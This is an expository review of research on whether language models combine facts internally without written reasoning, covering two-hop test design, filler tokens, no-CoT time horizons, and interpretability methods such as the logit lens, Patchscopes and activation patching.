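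The researchers trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people. From each model's loss, they calculated how much information it had learned under each of the three assumptions. For models that answered directly, the results were closest to two bits per parameter when the researchers assumed that the model stored each fact twice. Models that wrote out the intermediate person's name seemed to need only one copy, as expected if writing the name lets them reuse the same lookup.

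The evidence is indirect. It relies on the figure of two bits per parameter, but these models stored only about 1.6 on single-fact questions. The fit was loose, and less consistent for 12-layer models than for 4-layer ones. The researchers also did not find a clear trace of the bridge in the hidden states. Still, a quite different experiment by Feng and colleagues supports the two-copy explanation. In that experiment, a model with seven billion parameters used a new fact from its lower layers when the fact was the first hop, and from its upper layers when it was the second.

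Johnston and colleagues also tested which new questions the models could answer. They held out seven kinds of item from the two-hop training questions, while still teaching every single fact:

- particular people at the start of the chain
- particular people in the middle
- particular first relations
- particular final relations or attributes
- particular facts as the first hop
- particular facts as the second hop
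- complete questions, whose two facts the model had practised separately in the right positions

Without written reasoning, the models succeeded only on the complete questions. Ye and colleagues also found that a fact needs practice as a second hop, but Johnston and colleagues found that it needs practice as a first hop too. The reason for the difference is unclear. Their models were small and near the limit of what they could store, so they may have had no room for facts in positions where training had not required them.

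When a model has limited capacity, its final scores can also wrongly suggest that models of its kind cannot combine facts. In one version, each person had four relations instead of 17, and the training data still contained ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question. The models memorized the two-hop answers one at a time, hardly learned the single facts, and failed every kind of held-out question, although they had enough parameters to do better by combining facts. The researchers think that memorization lowered the loss faster at the start and left no capacity for learning the single facts.

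### Interpreting success and failure

If a model passes this kind of test and the training text was properly separated, it can't have memorized the composed fact. The checks on names and direct links must still rule out the other shortcuts. Passing those checks too would show that the model can combine at least some facts internally, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Llama 3 8B's 20% success rate is an average over questions the researchers chose, about facts the model learned in 20 passes over a tiny dataset. Its success rate on facts from the web could be higher or lower.

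A failure means little unless the model passes the fact check at the end of training, can combine the facts in writing, and passes the control with similar facts in the prompt. The tester should try several learning rates and ratios of two-hop examples to single facts, and report both loss and accuracy.

If the model still fails, the strength of the tester's conclusion depends on the number of questions. If the model answers none of 243 questions correctly, its true success rate is probably below about 1.2% (the usual approximation for a 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of questions). That limit applies only to facts learned in the same way and with the same amount of practice.

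Results from Balesni and colleagues show why this restriction matters. Llama 3 8B couldn't combine two invented facts, but it could combine an invented fact with a real one. Someone who saw only the failure might wrongly conclude that the model must write out its reasoning to link separately learned facts.

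## Comparing answers with and without written reasoning

Testers ask every question twice, with and without written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues' models failed to combine two invented facts without written reasoning, and this failure was informative only because the same models answered such questions well with it. If a model writes that Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the 1984 Games, it has both facts available and has understood the question. Its accuracy with written reasoning is a rough upper limit on its accuracy without it. GPT-4o scored 92.8% on the SOCRATES questions with written reasoning and 7.6% without, so it evidently understood nearly all the questions it failed to answer directly.

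The comparison is much less informative when a model answers correctly without written reasoning, because it could have memorized the answer. Balesni and colleagues warn that success on real-world questions may depend on the facts having appeared together in pretraining data.

### The four combinations of right and wrong

Testers should pair the two answers to each question:

| Without written reasoning | With written reasoning | Likely explanations | Next check |
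|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model inferred the answer, stored it, or guessed it from part of the question | Search the training data and run a deletion test |
| Wrong | Right | The model knows the facts but did not combine them internally | Ask for each fact without reasoning, in the same format |
| Right | Wrong | The model stored or guessed the answer, or made a slip in writing | Read the written steps |
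| Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks a fact or misread the question, or the reference answer is wrong | Ask for each fact and verify the reference answer |

Total scores don't show which questions a model answers correctly both ways. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in writing and 35 directly. If all 35 are among the 80, it answers the other 45 correctly only in writing. If only 20 are, it got 15 questions right directly but wrong in writing, and many of those 15 direct answers are probably guesses or stored answers. A single reply can also be right or wrong by luck, so it is better to ask each question several times.

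When a model answers correctly only if it writes out its reasoning, that is usually a sign that latent inference failed, but written reasoning also changes which single facts the model can recall. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, asked models to order or compare the dates of historical events, and kept only questions for which the model reliably knew every date. With thinking mode turned on, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, corrected 23 of 32 earlier failures. However, its consistency on the single facts fell from 87.7% to 82.3%, so researchers have to check recall of those facts with thinking mode both on and off.

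Even with thinking mode off, the prompt in this experiment asked for one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer. The 23 corrections therefore show the benefit of longer reasoning over short reasoning. The experiment is easy to mistake for a test of latent inference, so it helps to check the exact prompts when judging a published comparison.

Similar scores with and without written reasoning do not show latent inference either. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* found that on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, models were almost as accurate without written reasoning, unless the question or reply contained an equals sign. Many exam questions require only one fact, so a model can answer them without multi-step inference.

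### Getting a direct answer

There are several ways to stop a model from reasoning in writing, and they work best together:

- Tell the model to answer immediately. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, told the models not to "reason, deliberate, or work anything out" and to reply with exactly one word. Worked examples that go straight from question to answer also help.
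- Write the question as an unfinished sentence. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the natural next word is the answer.
- Prefill the reply, which means writing its first words for the model. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, started the replies of Anthropic's models with "Answer:".
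- Limit the length of the output. In the two-hop tests, Greenblatt allowed Gemini 3 Pro at most 20 tokens.
- Turn reasoning off and check how many reasoning tokens the service reports. GPT-6 Astra has no "off" setting, as the software developer Simon Willison notes, so testers have to rely on the count.
- Read the replies. Yang and colleagues exclude any that name the bridge before the answer or list several candidates.

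Discarding replies that contain written reasoning can distort the score. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a count before answering arithmetic problems, but it wrote out reasoning in 61% of replies. It got 67.4% of the problems right in the remaining replies. When they prefilled the start of the answer, it almost never reasoned in writing, and its accuracy was 57–58%. Models tend to write out reasoning on harder problems, so discarding those replies had left an easier set.

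The services for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did not allow prefilling. A tester who has to discard replies should also report the score with every discarded reply counted as wrong. In the Opus 4.5 example, that score would be 26% (67.4% of the 39% that remained), and the gap between 26% and 67% is so wide that readers should not rely on either figure.

### Hidden reasoning and unnatural formats

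Greenblatt's Gemini 3 Pro scores are uncertain because the requests went through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models, and it may not have returned all the reasoning. Greenblatt thought that unreturned reasoning had not inflated the scores much, because Gemini scored near chance on four-hop questions, which written reasoning should have made easy, and because raising the 20-token limit hardly changed its scores.

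These are good reasons to rule out long hidden reasoning, but weaker reasons to rule out short notes. For the question about Nikola Tesla and the element radon, the only intermediate step is the number 86, which a model could write in a token or two. Testers can remove this doubt by running an open model on their own machine, where they can see every token.

Scores can also depend on how a service runs the model. Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, got 18.9% of arithmetic problems right through OpenRouter but only 0.9% on their own machines. They did not identify which difference in setup caused the gap.

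The opposite risk is that an unnatural format makes a capable model fail. When the researchers ran the same Qwen model on their own machines, it got no four-digit multiplications right without worked examples and 90.6% right with ten. When they put names of fruits or animals between the question and the answer, accuracy fell to almost zero, because the model stopped using the short format and wrote long outputs. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 251 apparent failures to combine facts and judged that 70 (28%) were problems of scoring or format.

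A single-fact check in the same format can reveal this problem, because the model will then get facts wrong that it normally knows.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

A tester can give a model more computation without letting it reason in writing. Greenblatt, for example, added filler tokens in the two-hop tests. Each filler token passes through all the layers and can draw on the question before it, so the model can do more lookups in parallel. Filler adds no layers, though, so it does not lengthen the longest chain of steps the model can carry out.

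Another way is to repeat the question. In the Olympics question, the model reads Johansson's name before anything about the Olympics. When it reaches the name again in the second copy, it has already read the whole question, which may help it retrieve the relevant facts.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) report in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that two early models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler on common question-answering and maths tests. Greenblatt found that many later models do benefit. On 907 competition maths problems, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51% with a count to 300 as filler, and also to 51% when the prompt contained the question five times. In a control where the prompt told the model to expect filler but included none, accuracy was 45.8%, so the extra tokens evidently mattered more than the wording of the instruction.

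Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication, arithmetic with five to seven operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. They reported gains of up to 13 percentage points. Most models already found the code task easy, so the comparison across all 13 used the other two. These are some of the results with a count from 1 to 100:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, with filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, with filler |
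|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but its service did not allow prefilling, and the model wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its replies. The apparent gain comes from the remaining replies, which were probably to easier problems. The type of filler also matters, since Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting in this comparison but benefited from some other sequences.

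It isn't clear what models do with filler. For Opus 4.5, filler placed before the question made little difference, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the problem. But in one test of Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the researchers blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them, including the problem. Accuracy was 60.7%, almost the same as with ordinary filler (60.9%) and above the 57.3% without filler. The gain must therefore have come from something other than work on the problem at those positions, such as a change in how the model distributed its attention.

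An answer that follows fixed filler can still count as latent inference, because filler that is the same for every question cannot contain the bridge. Repeating the question doesn't reveal the bridge either. Testers should report these scores separately from scores for immediate answers, since the extra text gives the model more computation. They should also supply the filler themselves, because a model that writes its own could vary it from question to question and use it to record an intermediate result.

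Better scores with filler are not by themselves evidence of inference. None of these three tasks requires chaining facts from memory, and Gekhman and colleagues found that extra tokens can help a model recall a single fact. If filler raises the two-hop score, the tester should add the same filler to the single-fact questions to check whether it also improves recall.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

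A model can write plausible steps and then give an answer that doesn't depend on them. In the Olympics example, it could write "1984" but recall "United States" without using that year. A tester can check by changing 1984 to 1988 in the written reasoning and letting the model continue. If it now answers "South Korea", the final answer depends on the written year.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared this kind of text editing with a change made inside the model. For *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), they wrote 250 problems with chains of two to six invented facts, all supplied in the prompt. Qwen3-4B had to write the entity it reached at each step and then the answer. It did this correctly for 224 problems, which the researchers used for the experiment:

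1. For each step, they changed one fact in the prompt so that the step led to a different entity and the chain to a different final answer.
2. They ran the model on the changed prompt and saved its hidden states at the tokens where it wrote the new entity.
3. They ran the original problem again, replaced the hidden states for the original entity with the saved ones, and let the model finish.

The visible text still contained the original entity. The researchers counted a success only if the model gave the final answer that the changed fact implied, since any interference might cause a wrong answer.

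| Change | Model gave the predicted new answer |
|---|---|
| Hidden states at the written step, layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Same hidden states, placed elsewhere in the text | 11.3% |
| Hidden states of the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Visible text of the written step | 88.2% |

Most of the written steps therefore affected the answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing exaggerates how often they do, by about 11 percentage points overall and 20 points in two-step problems. Part of that gap may come from their method. They replaced the hidden states at one layer at a time, so the layers below still processed the original name and could pass it on to later tokens. Even changing the underlying fact in this way produced the new answer only 83% of the time. The true share of steps that affect the answer could lie between the two results.

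The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps, especially in longer chains. The predicted answer appeared after 68% of changes in two-step problems but only 30% in six-step problems. Both models worked with invented facts, so they could not have memorized the answers. With famous real facts, a model may rely less on its written steps because it can also recall the answer.

### Time horizons without written reasoning

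Some researchers summarize what a model can do without written reasoning as a *no-CoT time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in areas such as maths, coding and general knowledge. They had measured human times for some questions and used Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate many of the others. They then fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the human time.

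GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across all the models since 2019, the horizon doubled roughly every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). Ward and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds on what models can do, partly because reasoning models may be unused to giving such short answers.

In September 2026, a follow-up estimated that GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the tests were too easy, with Astra scoring at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. On the short-answer benchmarks, the fitted success rate fell only from 80% for one-minute tasks to 50% for tasks of two and a half hours, and the data did not provide a useful upper limit on the horizon.

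The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail every task. This lowered the estimate from two and a half hours to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered gave about nine minutes instead. Nobody has tested whether Astra would score zero on such long tasks, so the range of 15 to 40 minutes is partly a judgement.

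Part of Astra's improvement may come from looping, as Subramani suggested, but OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra is a looped model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes an open looped model called Nanbeige4.2-3B that passes each token through its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer passes. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka points out that this could also mean twice as many ordinary layers. Either way, two models that answer without written reasoning may be doing very different amounts of computation.

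A time horizon also doesn't separate inference from recall. If a model has memorized the answer to a problem that takes a person an hour, it gets the same credit as a model that solved it, and its horizon goes up. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks include some factual recall and say that the result tracks reasoning well but imperfectly.

Greenblatt found a clear case of this problem in older competition maths sets. Claude Opus 4.5 got 80–90% of the problems right without written reasoning, and did about as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. Greenblatt took this as strong evidence of memorization and switched to less familiar problems. Astra's success rate also depends only weakly on task length. Memorization could explain this, but so could tests that are too easy, or human completion times that poorly predict how difficult tasks are for Astra.

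A horizon in minutes also doesn't indicate how many facts a model can chain. Astra often missed the chained-fact questions, which Subramani thinks a person who knew the relevant facts could have answered in less than two minutes.

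## Looking for the intermediate entity inside the model

A model that answers the Olympics question by latent inference must represent the year 1984 somewhere in its hidden states, although the year appears in neither the question nor the reply. Researchers can look for it in open models, whose internals are available to inspect. The word "born" in the question's opening phrase, "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born", is a good place to start, because by then the model has processed everything it needs to work out the year but nothing about the Olympics.

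### Three ways to read a hidden state

The simplest method is the logit lens. A model normally turns only the top layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same calculation to a lower layer:

p(l, i) = softmax(W × LayerNorm(h(l, i)))

Here h(l, i) is the hidden state at position i after layer l, and LayerNorm is a standard rescaling step. Multiplying by W, the model's output matrix, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

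Suppose a model has a single token for "1984". With invented scores, the reading at "born" after layer 20 might look like this, if every other token is too improbable to matter:

| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| , (comma) | 6 | 403 | 66% |
| 1984 | 5 | 148 | 24% |
| in | 4 | 55 | 9% |
| 1985 | 2 | 7 | 1% |

The comma ranks first because the lens shows what the model would write next, and a comma follows "born" in the question. But 1984 is 20 times as probable as 1985, and the text mentions neither. If the probability of 1984 was still close to zero after layer 5, the year became readable between the two layers.

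Real models often split a year into several tokens, which makes it harder to detect a year as the intermediate entity. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, so 1984 starts with the same digit, "1", as every other year from 1000 to 1999, and checking only the first token would reveal almost nothing about which year the model has represented.

The logit lens also assumes that lower layers represent words in the same format as the top layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that this assumption fails for some models. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens produced no interpretable readings before layer 21, while the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, did.

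A second method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from hidden states. For birth years, a researcher would record the model's hidden states for many people, train the probe to predict each person's birth year, and test it on people it wasn't trained on. Without that test, the probe could appear to work just by memorizing which year goes with which name.

Probes can detect a bridge entity that the logit lens shows only weakly. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined models that pass hidden states, instead of words, from one reasoning step to the next. The logit lens gave the intermediate result an average probability of 36–71%, depending on the step, while a linear probe identified it with close to 100% confidence.

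The third method, Patchscopes, has the model describe a hidden state in words. Biran and colleagues used it to measure the layers at which bridges and answers appeared in LLaMA 2 13B. For the Olympics question, it works like this:

1. Run the question and save the hidden state at "born" after some layer.
2. Write a second prompt with a few examples of a name followed by a description, such as Samsung and a phrase about the company, and end it with a placeholder, "x".
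3. Run the second prompt, replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one, and let the model continue.

If the model writes "1984 was a leap year", the reading has succeeded. The second prompt mentions neither Johansson nor a birth year, so any information about them must come from the saved state.

However, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Patchscopes* that the model can add facts of its own during the second run. In one example, they gave Vicuna 13B the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" and had it describe the hidden state after each layer. The first two layers produced a description of Wales, and layer 5 produced a description of the title held by the Prince of Wales's wife. The description at layer 6 identified Diana, gave the years of her birth and death, and named her husband. A tester looking for a birth year or a spouse would count the layer 6 description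 as a success, even if the saved state represented only Diana herself.

The same ability helped Patchscopes in a comparison with probes. On 12 kinds of attribute in GPT-J, it did significantly better than a trained probe on six, about as well on five and worse on one. Given the hidden state for a company and a prompt asking for its chief executive, it found the right name 48% of the time, compared with 5% for the probe. However, the probes had little training data, and Patchscopes was counted as correct if any choice of layer in the second prompt worked. In a two-hop test, a method that can look up the bridge itself may also report one that the model never retrieved while answering.

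### Testing both hops in Llama 2

In February 2024, before building SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues published a study that used the logit lens to look for both hops in LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Its dataset, TwoHopFact, contains 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The dataset pairs each one with a one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity, here "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

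To test the first hop, the researchers defined a recall score, which is the log probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of the bridge's name, read at the end of the phrase describing it. They changed the phrase so it no longer described Stevie Wonder, either by replacing the song with "Thriller" or replacing "the singer" with "a plagiarist". A prompt passed if the recall score for Stevie Wonder was higher with the original phrase. Half of the prompts would pass by chance.

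Each change controls for a different association. If the title "Superstition" favours Stevie Wonder whatever the relation, it will also do so in the prompt about a plagiarist. If the words "the singer of" favour famous singers in general, they will also do so before "Thriller".

For the second hop, the researchers tested whether a stronger representation of the bridge made the model answer the two prompts more alike. They measured the similarity with a consistency score:

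C = −½H(p₂, p₁) − ½H(p₁, p₂)

Here p₂ and p₁ are the model's next-token probabilities after the two-hop and one-hop prompts, and H is cross-entropy, which penalizes disagreement between them. The comparison works even if the model has the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother, because a model that goes through the bridge entity should favour the same wrong name after both prompts.

They then changed the hidden state x at the end of the descriptive phrase very slightly, in the direction that raises the recall score R fastest:

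x(α) = x + α∇R(x)

A prompt passed if C began to rise as α increased from zero. Chance is again 50%, which the researchers confirmed with an untrained model. These are the pass rates at the best layer for each test:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song replaced | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation replaced | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

A pass shows the direction of a change but not its size. Raising the bridge's probability from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as raising it to one half. If a model recalled the bridge for some prompts and passed half of the others by luck, a pass rate of 78% would mean that it recalled the bridge for 56% of prompts. By the same reasoning, a second-hop rate of 61% would mean that it used the bridge for only 22%.

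The 7B model passed both tests for up to 46% of prompts when the researchers replaced the song, compared with 25% expected by chance. But the model passed the separate tests at rates of 71% and 64%, which would give a combined rate of 45% if the results were independent. Prompts that passed one test were therefore hardly more likely than others to pass the other, so the combined figure adds little evidence that the two hops work together.

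Combined pass rates were much higher for some types of question. In the best case, 12 of the 52 types had a rate above 64%. The paper's abstract describes a reasoning pathway used in more than 80% of prompts for certain types, but 80% was the threshold for each hop separately. The researchers squared it to get the 64% threshold for the combined test.

The finding that only the first hop improved with model size drew the most attention. Yang and colleagues suggested that this could explain why the compositionality gap had not shrunk in larger GPT-3 models, since a larger model might identify the bridge more often without using it any better. The finding is now mainly of historical interest, because it describes three models from 2023 and newer models answer many more two-hop questions correctly. The method also tracked the bridge's effect through one layer at a time, so it would miss some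 of a model's use of information spread over several layers.

### Country and year bridges in SOCRATES

The best models in the SOCRATES study did far better when the bridge was a country than when it was a year. Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes to check whether countries were also easier to find in a model's hidden states. They tested Mistral 7B v0.3 on questions for which it knew both single facts. They took the hidden states from every layer at the end of the phrase describing the bridge, inserted each one at every layer of the second prompt, and generated three continuations each time. They counted a reading as successful if any of the three contained the bridge.

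The model generated the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year. This fits the idea that models fail on year questions partly because they don't form a clear representation of the year. The researchers removed an example about Syria from the usual Patchscopes prompt because it might have made the model more likely to generate country names.

Even so, part of the difference may come from the reading method. Most country questions ask where a university is, and a description of a university usually mentions its country. If the hidden state represented only the International Graduate School of English, the model could still describe it as a university in South Korea, which would count as finding the bridge. A description of an actor is less likely to include a birth year. A tester could check this by applying Patchscopes to the hidden state at the end of the university's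 name in an unrelated sentence and measuring how often it produces the country.

Yang and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because their method counts a bridge only if the model can name it from one hidden state, without the rest of the question. Missed bridges do lower the rates, but facts the model adds during the second run can raise them.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

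If a model looks up the bridge and then uses it to find the answer, the bridge should become readable first. Liu and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with Patchscopes and MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. They chose questions for which GPT-J or Llama 3 8B gave the right final answer and also knew every single fact. They looked for the first bridge at the end of the head entity's name and for the answer at the end of the question, and recorded the earliest layer at which each could be read. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

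| Hops | First bridge, average layer | Answer, average layer | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% of 258 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% of 185 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% of 116 |

The last column covers only questions for which Patchscopes could read both entities. In more than a third of the two-hop questions, the answer was readable before the intermediate entity. Liu and colleagues say they saw no inversion with two hops, which is true of the averages but not of these questions.

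The evidence is weaker for GPT-J. On four-hop questions, its first bridge appeared at layer 5.4 on average and the answer at layer 9.5, which is the expected order. The Llama result also depends on how much noise the researchers removed. Descriptions from early layers are often random text that may happen to contain a common country or city. When the researchers kept only the 10% of descriptions most similar to the questions, Llama's four-hop averages were almost equal, at layer 5.9 for the bridge and 5.8 for the answer.

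To test whether an answer that is readable early affects the final reply, the researchers replaced individual hidden states with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the head entity. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the end of the question lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing them at the head entity. In Llama 3, replacing the states at the end of the question had a much smaller effect. GPT-J, the weaker model, may therefore have relied more on early associations between the question and the answer.

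Even for two-hop questions, the order in which the bridge entity and the answer appear inside the model is weak evidence of how the model reached the answer. The model may guess the answer early from the wording and then also reach it through the bridge entity, or it may represent the bridge entity first but still retrieve the answer by another route.

### A readable bridge may not be used

Ye and colleagues showed that the bridge can be readable before a model can reliably combine facts in new ways. They applied the logit lens at different stages of training to their eight-layer model, which was trained from scratch on invented facts. Early in training, the model had memorized its two-hop examples and could answer almost no new combinations, but the lens already recovered the right bridge in 92% of cases. This figure rose only to 99% after the model had learned to combine practised facts.

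This happened because single-fact and two-hop questions began the same way, so the model had learned to output the bridge at that point whatever came next. Ordinary English can have a similar effect. After "the singer of 'Superstition'", a writer might add a comma and the name Stevie Wonder. Yang and colleagues found that raising the recall score in most middle and upper layers of LLaMA 2 7B made the name more likely after such a comma. They took this as support for their score, but it also means a high score may reflect a possible next phrase instead of a step towards the name of Wonder's mother.

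The similarity between hidden states was more informative. When Ye and colleagues' model began to combine facts, its hidden states for the same bridge became more similar across different questions, as measured by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. With real facts, a tester could check whether the state for "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" is closer to the state for "the year Apple released the first Macintosh", also 1984, than to states for similar phrases about 1985. Such clustering doesn't prove that the model uses the bridge. In larger models and on three-hop questions, the clusters formed well before the model could answer new combinations of facts.

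The bridge may also be readable only because it is associated with the head. Johansson's name could make 1984 readable even in a question that has nothing to do with her birth. A researcher can test for this by keeping the name but asking about the year she won a Tony Award (2010). If 1984 is just as readable as before, it probably comes from the name.

Failing to find the bridge entity is weak evidence against multi-step inference, because the method may be unable to detect it. One check is to run the same method on "The year Scarlett Johansson was born in is", which the model completes with 1984. The year must be readable in the top layer, because the model outputs it next, so only the lower layers test the method. If the method can't find the year in those layers, its failure on the two-hop question is not good evidence that the model skipped the year.

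### Controls

The most basic control is to look for wrong bridges of the same type. A method that reports 1984 for people born in 1984 is informative only if it rarely reports 1984 for other people. This control matters most when a tester searches many layers. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, so trying every pair of layers three times gives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 descriptions per question. If each description has a 0.1% chance of mentioning the right year by luck, at least one will mention it for about 95% of questions. The tester should choose the layers on one set of questions and measure success on another.

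Another useful comparison is with questions the model gets wrong despite knowing both facts. If the bridge is just as readable in failures as in successes, its presence can't explain why the model succeeds. Published results differ. Liu and colleagues found that entities later in the chain were readable less often when GPT-J and Llama 3 failed. In Zhang and colleagues' small model, the lower layers built the right bridge even for questions the model got wrong, and Biran and colleagues' experiments suggest that some bridges form too late to be useful. Because failed questions may involve more obscure entities, the comparison should be within one relation type and between entities of similar fame.

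The tester also needs some questions whose composed fact the model has certainly memorized. With invented facts, the tester can easily create these by adding sentences like "Russ's spouse was born in Showing" to the training text for some couples and leaving them out for others. If bridge entities such as Hay are equally readable in both groups, the tester can't use their readability to tell whether the model recalled an answer or inferred it.

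In small models, the bridge can be either unclear or readable when an answer is memorized, so treating an unclear bridge as the sign of recall would miss some cases. Early in training, when Zhang and colleagues' model was still answering from memory, the answer became probable before the bridge had clearly formed. Ye and colleagues' model was also answering from memory when its bridge was readable in 92% of cases.

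Methods that describe hidden states in words need one more control, in which the describing model gets only the original question and no hidden state. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks, the hidden states seemed to add nothing to what the describing model could get from the text. A describing model that reads Johansson's name can supply 1984 from its own memory, so a correct description would be no evidence that the tested model had represented the year.

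## Changing the intermediate entity and watching the answer

A researcher who finds 1984 in a model's hidden states still doesn't know whether the answer to the Olympics question depends on it. To find out, they can replace 1984 with another year inside the model and see whether the answer changes to match. The usual method is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one saved from another run.

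Emma Stone is an American actor like Scarlett Johansson, but she was born in 1988, when South Korea hosted the Summer Olympics. The experiment has three steps:

1. Ask the question about Stone, and save the hidden state at the word "born" after a chosen layer.
2. Ask the question about Johansson, and replace the hidden state at "born" after the same layer with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and record the probability of each country.

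If the model uses the year to look up the host, it should now answer "South Korea", although the question still names Johansson. If it recalls a stored answer about Johansson, or guesses from the words "hosted in the country of", it should still answer "United States".

The model might also give some other answer, such as "France". This is much weaker evidence than "South Korea", because almost any damage to a hidden state can change a model's answer, even a memorized one. About 20 countries have hosted the Summer Games, so damage alone would rarely produce the one that hosted in 1988. Luck is even less likely if a state for 1976 also leads to "Canada" and one for 1992 to "Spain".

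### Choosing the replacement

The saved state may contain more than the year. If it came from a question about a South Korean actor born in 1988, the model could answer "South Korea" because of the actor's nationality. A question about Stone avoids that problem, but the model might have memorized which country hosted the Olympics in her birth year, and the saved state might trigger that memory. Researchers can guard against this by taking states from several unrelated phrases for the same year, such as "In the year George H. W. Bush won the presidency". If the model answers "South Korea" with each of these states, the year they share is the most likely reason.

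It is also safer to put the first hop at the start of the question. When the model reaches "born" in the Olympics question, it has not yet read anything about the Olympics, so the saved state is unlikely to contain the host country as an answer. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model reads "spouse" before the song, so its hidden state at "Imagine" could already contain Yoko Ono, and copying that state into another question might simply transfer the answer. Any worked examples in the prompt should also be about something other than the Olympics, or the model may predict what comes next.

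Whether a patch changes the answer can depend on its position and layer. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) tested this on single facts, using pairs of prompts with the same relation but different entities. Replacing the hidden state at the entity's name in early and middle layers switched the answer to the other entity's in 90–100% of cases. Replacing the state at the last word of the prompt in those layers worked only about 2.4% of the time. In late layers the pattern reversed, with success rates of 2–4% at the name and 88–97% at the last word, because the information had moved there.

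An unchanged answer to the Olympics question may therefore mean only that the researcher patched "born" in too late a layer, after the model had passed 1984 on to later words. Patching the last word in a late layer would probably change the answer, but it would not show whether the model used the year, because that state may already contain the answer. Patching "born" over a range of layers is more informative.

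A patch can also have a partial effect, which the researcher would miss by recording only the top answer. Du, Mondorf and colleagues, whose experiment on memorized answers appears below, use a measure that shows how much of the original answer's support remains:

share kept = (score after the patch − score in the other run) ÷ (score in the original run − score in the other run)

The scores are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Suppose "United States" scores 12 in the Johansson run, 4 in the Stone run and 6 after the patch. The share kept is (6 − 4) ÷ (12 − 4), or 25%. The researcher should make the same calculation for "South Korea", the predicted answer, to check that its score rose as the score for "United States" fell.

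### Replacing Texas with California

The best-known swap of this kind is in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it assigned 98% probability to the completion "Austin". They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made of 30 million features that each tend to activate for a recognizable concept. They then picked out a group of features related to Texas in general, excluding any specific to Dallas or Austin, and used this group instead of copying a whole hidden state.

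Next they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the corresponding features for California. Returning to the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model now answered "Sacramento". They repeated the swap with features from four other prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues report the following results:

| City in the other prompt | Features switched on | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
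|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
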